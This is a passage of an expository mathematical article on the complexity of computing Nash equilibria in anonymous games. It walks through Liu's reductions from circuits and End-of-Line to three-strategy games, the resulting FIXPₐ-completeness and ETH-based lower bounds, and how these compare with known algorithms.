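The 2015 method recovers a share of 0.8 as 0.7992, and even this error is too large for an exact proof. Liu again gives each player a label and a share, but uses labels close to 2/3 instead of shrinking scales. If the strategies are A, B and C, a player's label is her probability of choosing A or B, and her share, the fraction of that probability on B, stores her value.

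A small example with more convenient labels shows how to read a share exactly. Player 1 has label 0.5 and share θ₁, and player 2 has label 0.6 and share θ₂. Let K be the number of them who choose A or B, and L the number who choose B. Give a third player the payoff

10 · L · (−1)^K.

She earns −10 if one opponent chooses B and the other chooses C. If neither chooses C, she earns 10 for each opponent on B. The first case has probability 0.2θ₁ + 0.3θ₂. Both opponents avoid C with probability 0.3, and the average number on B is then θ₁ + θ₂. Her expected payoff is therefore

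−10 · (0.2θ₁ + 0.3θ₂) + 10 · 0.3 · (θ₁ + θ₂) = θ₁.

Player 1 chooses A and B exactly half the time each, so she reverses the sign of player 2's contribution half the time, and its average is zero. Player 2's label is 0.6, so she does not cancel player 1's contribution in the same way.

To select a player with another label δ, one replaces −1 with ζ = 1 − 1/δ and uses a payoff proportional to L · ζ^(K−1). Its expected value is a sum with one term for each opponent. The term for opponent j is her probability of choosing B, multiplied by a factor

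1 − w + wζ = 1 − w/δ

for every other opponent, where w is that opponent's label. The factor is zero when w = δ, so ζ is a root of the polynomial 1 − w + wz for the selected player. Every term except her own contains this zero. The remaining factors are known numbers, and dividing by them leaves her share.

Two players can also share a label. If L is replaced with the number of pairs of opponents on B and the power of ζ is adjusted, the expected payoff gives the product of the two players' shares, which circuits need for multiplication. The circuits in Liu's proof use only three operations: 1 − x, the smaller of 2x and 1, and (1 + x)(1 + y)/4.

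### Making the labels exact

All of this fails if the labels are even slightly wrong. If player 1's total were 0.51 instead of 0.5, the factor that should be zero would be 1 − 0.51/0.5 = −0.02, and player 2's share would affect the reading.

Liu makes the labels exact by combining two conditions. Let E be the amount by which the average number of all players on A or B exceeds its intended value. Apart from tiny adjustments that carry out the circuit's calculations, a main player earns nothing from C. From A or B she earns the excess among her opponents, which is E minus the error in her own label. For every main player who uses both A and C, this excess must be zero, so her label is wrong by exactly E.

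The second condition comes from a pool of auxiliary players, whose payoffs resemble rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium they counteract the main players' errors. With h main players and R players in the pool, their response makes

E = −hE / (R − 1).

The two sides have opposite signs unless E is zero. For instance, suppose there are ten main players and 22 in the pool, and every main label is 0.01 too high. The main players would be indifferent only if E were 0.01, but the pool would make E about −0.005.

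This argument works only if every main player uses both A and C, which is not obvious while the labels may still be wrong. Liu therefore first obtains rough bounds on the labels and compares the equilibrium with an imagined profile in which they are exact. Payoffs in the two profiles are close enough to show that every main player uses both strategies. Each main player must then be indifferent between A and C, which removes the remaining error in the labels.

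A circuit with G operations becomes a game with at most 12G + 2 players. Each solution of the circuit corresponds to exactly one equilibrium, and the game has no other equilibria. If the circuit has only one solution and it is irrational, the game has only one equilibrium, which is also irrational.

### Getting close to an exact equilibrium

Instead of computing an exact equilibrium, one can look for a profile with rational probabilities within distance ε of an exact equilibrium. A profile with small regret may still be farther than ε from every exact equilibrium. The class FIXPₐ contains the corresponding problems of finding a rational point close to an exact fixed point.

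Liu proved that finding a profile within ε of an exact equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete for anonymous games with three strategies, when ε is part of the input. The problem is also FIXPₐ-complete for general games with three or more players. Liu's construction encodes a circuit as a game, and a profile within ε of an exact equilibrium gives values within 16ε of an exact solution of the circuit.

Liu measures distance by squaring the differences between corresponding probabilities, averaging over all players and strategies, and taking the square root. In a game with 1,000 players and three strategies, one player could use entirely the wrong strategy and the distance would be only about 0.026. With n players and three strategies, asking for a distance of at most ε/√(3n) guarantees that every probability is within ε, so the averaging does not make the problem easier.

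Finding a profile with small regret is no harder than finding one close to an exact equilibrium. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, a profile close enough to an exact equilibrium has small regret, and the required distance can be written with polynomially many digits.

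## Can an error of 1/n be reached in polynomial time?

Probably not, at least with three strategies. Liu proved this in 2026 under ETH for PPAD, the hypothesis that finding another end of a long path takes exponential time. If the hypothesis holds, every deterministic algorithm that finds 1/n-approximate equilibria in three-strategy anonymous games needs time

n^((log n)^(1−o(1))),

where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. This is more than any polynomial, because the exponent keeps growing. The bound holds even when every payoff is a multiple of 1/(4n), so the hard games don't need the tiny payoff differences that make nearly exact equilibria hard to find.

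An FPTAS would take polynomial time at ε = 1/n, so under the hypothesis none exists. Cheng and colleagues had thought it plausible that some error n^(−c), with c above 1, requires quasi-polynomial time. Under the hypothesis, Liu's theorem proves this for c = 1 and therefore for every larger c. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm achieves every c below 1 in polynomial time, so together the two results settle which fixed powers of n can be reached in polynomial time. Neither covers an error such as (log n)/n, which is larger than 1/n but eventually smaller than n^(−0.99).

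The consequence is stronger for well-supported equilibria, because the earlier argument with dummy players then shows that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a well-supported error of n^(−c) for any c > 0.

### Why the result is not PPAD-completeness

Daskalakis and colleagues pointed out that proving the problem PPAD-complete, the usual way to show that an equilibrium problem is hard, would not work here. Known algorithms reach an error of 1/n in quasi-polynomial time, so if the problem were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD could be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

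Liu instead translates End-of-Line circuits of total length M into a much larger game, with 2^(M^(1/2+o(1))) players, or roughly 2^√M. For M = 10,000, that is roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ players. Writing out the game takes more than polynomial time, but far less than the roughly 2^M steps needed to solve the original problem under the hypothesis. A fast algorithm for the game would therefore still contradict the hypothesis.

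The lower bound for two-player games relies on the same trade-off. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) turns circuits of length M into a game with about 2^√M strategies per player, so a single choice can specify about √M bits. Players in Liu's games have only three strategies each, so the information has to come from the number of players choosing each strategy.

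### From best responses to cubic equations

The proof begins with the translation of circuits into a two-strategy polymatrix game with about M players, where any equilibrium with a small enough constant error yields a solution to the original problem. Liu then replaces the players' best responses with equations of the form

xᵢ³ = cᵢ + Σⱼ dᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the sum leaves out xᵢ itself and the sizes of the coefficients on the right add up to at most 1.

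Cubes are useful because repeated cube roots approximate a best response. Suppose a player's advantage from strategy 1, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is 0.01. Taking cube roots repeatedly gives 0.215, 0.60, 0.84 and then 0.94. Starting from −0.01 gives the same numbers with a minus sign. If the player then plays strategy 1 with probability (1 + y)/2, where y is the final value, she uses her better strategy about 97% of the time in either case.

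When the advantage is much closer to zero, the result is less decisive, but the wrong strategy is then only slightly worse than the right one. In the games Liu starts from, four exact cube roots are enough to keep every regret below 0.007. Each root takes one equation, such as x₂³ = x₁. The number of roots per player is fixed, so the number m of variables is still about M.

### Labels on a grid

In the anonymous game, each variable has a main player who chooses among strategies A, B and C. Her reference point is a pair of intended probabilities for A and B. The value of her variable is the difference between her actual and intended probability of A, divided by a very small number. The reference points act as labels, so a payoff has to depend on small moves away from one of them but not on moves away from the others.

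We can describe such a payoff with a polynomial H(a, b), where a and b are the probabilities of A and B. H should be zero at every reference point and have zero slope there in both directions, except that its slope in the a-direction should be 1 at the selected player's point. Small moves by the other players then have almost no effect on the sum of H over all players.

Suppose four players have reference points at the corners of a square, with a equal to 0.1 or 0.2 and b equal to 0.3 or 0.4. To select the player at (0.1, 0.3), we can use

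H(a, b) = (a − 0.1)(2 − 10a)²(4 − 10b).

The squared factor removes the first-order effect of the two players with a = 0.2. The first and last factors are both zero at (0.1, 0.4), so the player there has no first-order effect either. The sum rises by about 0.00098 if the selected player raises her probability of A by 0.001, but by only 0.00001 if the other three do so instead.

For m players with distinct values of a and no second probability, the same kind of polynomial has degree 2m − 1. On a grid with √m rows and √m columns, the polynomial only has to select a row and a column, so a degree of about 3√m is enough. With 10,000 players, the degree falls from 19,999 to 298.

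An actual payoff depends on the count, so no payoff table can contain H itself. But the distribution of the count determines every moment, meaning every sum of powers of the players' probabilities. Liu shows that, near the reference points, one can convert H into a table of about the same degree whose expected payoff changes, to first order, by the same amount as the sum of H.

The grid resembles the one that Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart used to prove that covers must be large, but Liu adds payoffs that let players react to the differences between crowds.

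### Keeping the payoffs bounded

A payoff table needs an entry for every count, even counts that almost never occur. A polynomial can be enormous at an extreme count, and rescaling the table to the range from 0 to 1 would then make all the useful differences between payoffs too small to matter.

To prevent this, Liu multiplies each entry by a number slightly below 1, once for every opponent who chose A or B. If there are T such opponents and the number is 0.9, for example, an entry of T³ becomes T³ · 0.9ᵀ, which never exceeds about 1,149. T³ alone reaches 10¹⁸ when T is a million.

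Damping also changes the expected payoff. Apart from an overall factor, it has the same effect as slightly altering each opponent's probabilities by a known formula. Liu constructs the selecting polynomial for these altered probabilities, so it still picks out the right player.

The polynomial's coefficients can still make the damped entries as large as 2^O(√m · log m). The proof compensates by adding dummy players, who get a payoff of 1 from C and 0 from A or B. If the payoffs run from −Q to Q before rescaling, a regret of 1/n afterwards corresponds to 2Q/n on the original scale, so increasing n makes the permitted error as small as the construction needs.

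### Holding the averages steady

When the error is exactly 1/n, about one dummy player on average may choose A or B. The earlier argument about FPTASs fails at this error for the same reason.

Liu solves this problem with a pool of auxiliary players like the one in the proof about exact equilibria. When other players choose a strategy too often, the pool chooses it less. Suppose there are 1,001 pool players and the dummies raise the average number of players choosing A by one. Each pool player then lowers her probability of choosing A by about 0.001. Together they lower that average by 1.001, which leaves an error of −0.001. A larger pool makes the remaining error smaller.

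Each pool player rarely chooses A or B, so the number of pool players choosing A and the number choosing B are approximately independent Poisson variables. The payoff tables can account for these variables in advance without distinguishing one pool player from another.

The steady averages also let a main player respond to her own value, even though the count she faces leaves out her choice. If 50 players choose A on average and her opponents account for 49.7 of them, her own probability of A must be 0.3. Liu extends this idea to cubes with a payoff that depends on how many pairs and triples of opponents choose A. The expected payoff is the cube of her deviation from her reference point, plus errors that depend on the sum of all players' squared probabilities of A and the sum of their cubed probabilities.

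These two sums are the same for every main player, so it takes only two more auxiliary players to control the errors. Their intended probabilities of A are 1/4 and 1/2. With these values, a small deviation by the second player has no first-order effect on the payoff that controls the first, because

2 · (1/4) · (1/2) − (1/2)² = 0.

One can therefore prove that the first player uses all three strategies, find how far she deviates, and then do the same for the second player.

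### Turning indifference into equations

A main player's payoffs, before rescaling, are as follows:

- C pays 0.
- B pays, on average, her intended total probability of A and B minus her actual total.
- A pays the same as B, plus a small multiple of the right-hand side of her cubic equation minus its left-hand side.

If she is nearly indifferent among all three strategies, comparing B with C shows that her total is nearly right, and comparing A with B shows that her equation nearly holds.

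A player with small regret can still be far from indifferent if she uses some strategy very rarely, so the proof has to rule out such rare use. If a main player hardly ever chose A, her variable xᵢ would be a large negative number. Then −xᵢ³ would be positive and outweigh everything else in the comparison, so she would gain by moving probability from B to A. If she hardly ever chose B, she would gain by moving probability from A to B.

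The cubes also keep the variables in range. The payoffs estimate the other players' variables with an error that can grow with the square of the largest variable, which at first has no bound. Let X be the largest absolute value of any variable. In the equation for the variable that attains it, the left-hand side has size X³, while the right-hand side has size at most max(X, 1), plus errors of order X².

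Even with the largest errors that the argument tolerates, if X = 2, a quantity that is at least 7.2 would have to be at most 2.6. The gap widens for larger X, so every variable is below 2 in absolute value. The estimates are then accurate, and the variables solve the original equations to within a fixed small error. The argument would fail for linear equations, because an error of order X² could grow faster than both sides.

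### The arithmetic

The number of players n is a fixed power of the bound on the damped entries, apart from factors polynomial in m. Its logarithm is therefore of order √m · log m. Since m is about M,

log n ≈ √M, so M ≈ (log n)².

An exponential lower bound for the original problem now becomes

2^M ≈ 2^((log n)²) = n^(log n),

with logarithms to base 2. The o(1) in the theorem covers the factors ignored here. In the example with M = 10,000 and n = 2¹⁰⁰, the hypothesis demands about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is n¹⁰⁰.

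The square root is essential. If the reference points lay on a line, log n would be about M and the lower bound would be only about n, which is useless because reading the payoff tables already takes longer. The bound would also be about n if the first step of the proof produced M² variables instead of about M.

Finally, Liu rounds every payoff down to a multiple of 1/(4n). This changes any player's regret by at most 1/(2n), so a 1/n-approximate equilibrium of the rounded game has regret at most 3/(2n) in the original game, which is within the 2/n that the construction allows.

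With the constants in the proof, even a system of two equations becomes a game whose number of players has more than a million digits. The theorem describes how running times grow as n tends to infinity, so it does not rule out a practical algorithm for games of ordinary size.

### How far the result depends on the hypothesis

Nobody has proved ETH for PPAD, but Rubinstein gave one reason to believe it. An algorithm that can run the End-of-Line circuits but cannot read their gates must run them exponentially many times.

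Liu's construction would still rule out an FPTAS under a considerably weaker assumption. Suppose End-of-Line takes only 2^(M^β) steps for some β below 1. The same arithmetic then gives a lower bound of about

n^((log n)^(2β−1)).

With β = 0.9, the exponent is about (log n)^0.8, which still grows without limit. The bound exceeds every polynomial as long as β is above 1/2, so this argument against an FPTAS would fail only if an algorithm for End-of-Line brought the exponent in its running time down to about √M.

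The theorem covers only deterministic algorithms because Liu assumes the hypothesis only for them, as Deng and colleagues do for games with few players. A randomised algorithm, such as Goldberg and Turchetta's for an error of n^(−1/4), could in principle do better. But a randomised version of the hypothesis would give the same lower bound for randomised algorithms, because the translation from circuits to games uses no randomness and any proposed solution to End-of-Line is quick to check.

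### Two strategies and more than three

The grid needs two free probabilities per player, but a player with two strategies has only one. The reference points would therefore have to lie on a line, where the arithmetic gives no useful result. At an error of 1/n, the best known algorithm for two strategies takes time n^O(log n), and Liu leaves open whether a similar lower bound holds.

Games with more than three strategies have no FPTAS either, under the same hypothesis. We can turn a three-strategy game into a larger one by replacing each payoff U with (1 + U)/2 and adding strategies whose payoff is always 0. An FPTAS for the larger game could find a well-supported equilibrium with an error of 1/(2n). No player would use the extra strategies in that equilibrium, so it would also be an equilibrium of the original game with an error of 1/n.

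### The gap between the bounds

For three strategies, Liu's lower bound does not match the best known algorithm. At an error of 1/n, the Fourier method from *The Fourier Transform of Poisson Multinomial Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* has an exponent of order (log n / log log n)², while the lower bound has an exponent of about log n. The last column of the table sets all hidden constants to 1 and ignores the o(1).

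| | Time at error 1/n | Exponent of n when log₂ n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound under ETH for PPAD | n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) | 1,000 |
| Fourier method | n^O((log n / log log n)²) | about 10,000 |
| Central limit theorem method | n^O(log⁴ n) | 10¹² |

For two-player games, the upper and lower bounds on running time nearly match, even when the error ε shrinks as the number of strategies k grows. The sampling algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes time k^O(log k/ε²). Assuming ETH for PPAD and the PCP for PPAD conjecture, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* gives a lower bound of k^((log k/ε²)^(1−o(1))) for errors well above 1/√k.

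In three-strategy anonymous games, an algorithm that goes through an entire cover cannot do much better than the Fourier method, because every cover for an error of 1/n has at least n^Ω((log n / log log n)²) distributions. The family of crowds behind that bound and Liu's hard games both use grids of roughly (log n)² players, ignoring powers of log log n. The exponent of the cover bound has an extra factor of about log n because each player on the grid in the family of crowds can take any of polynomially many values, or about log n bits of information, while each variable in Liu's games is accurate only to within a fixed error and so carries a constant number of bits. Raising the lower bound from Liu's games to the level of the cover bound with a similar grid would require each player to store about log n bits and the others to respond to all of them.
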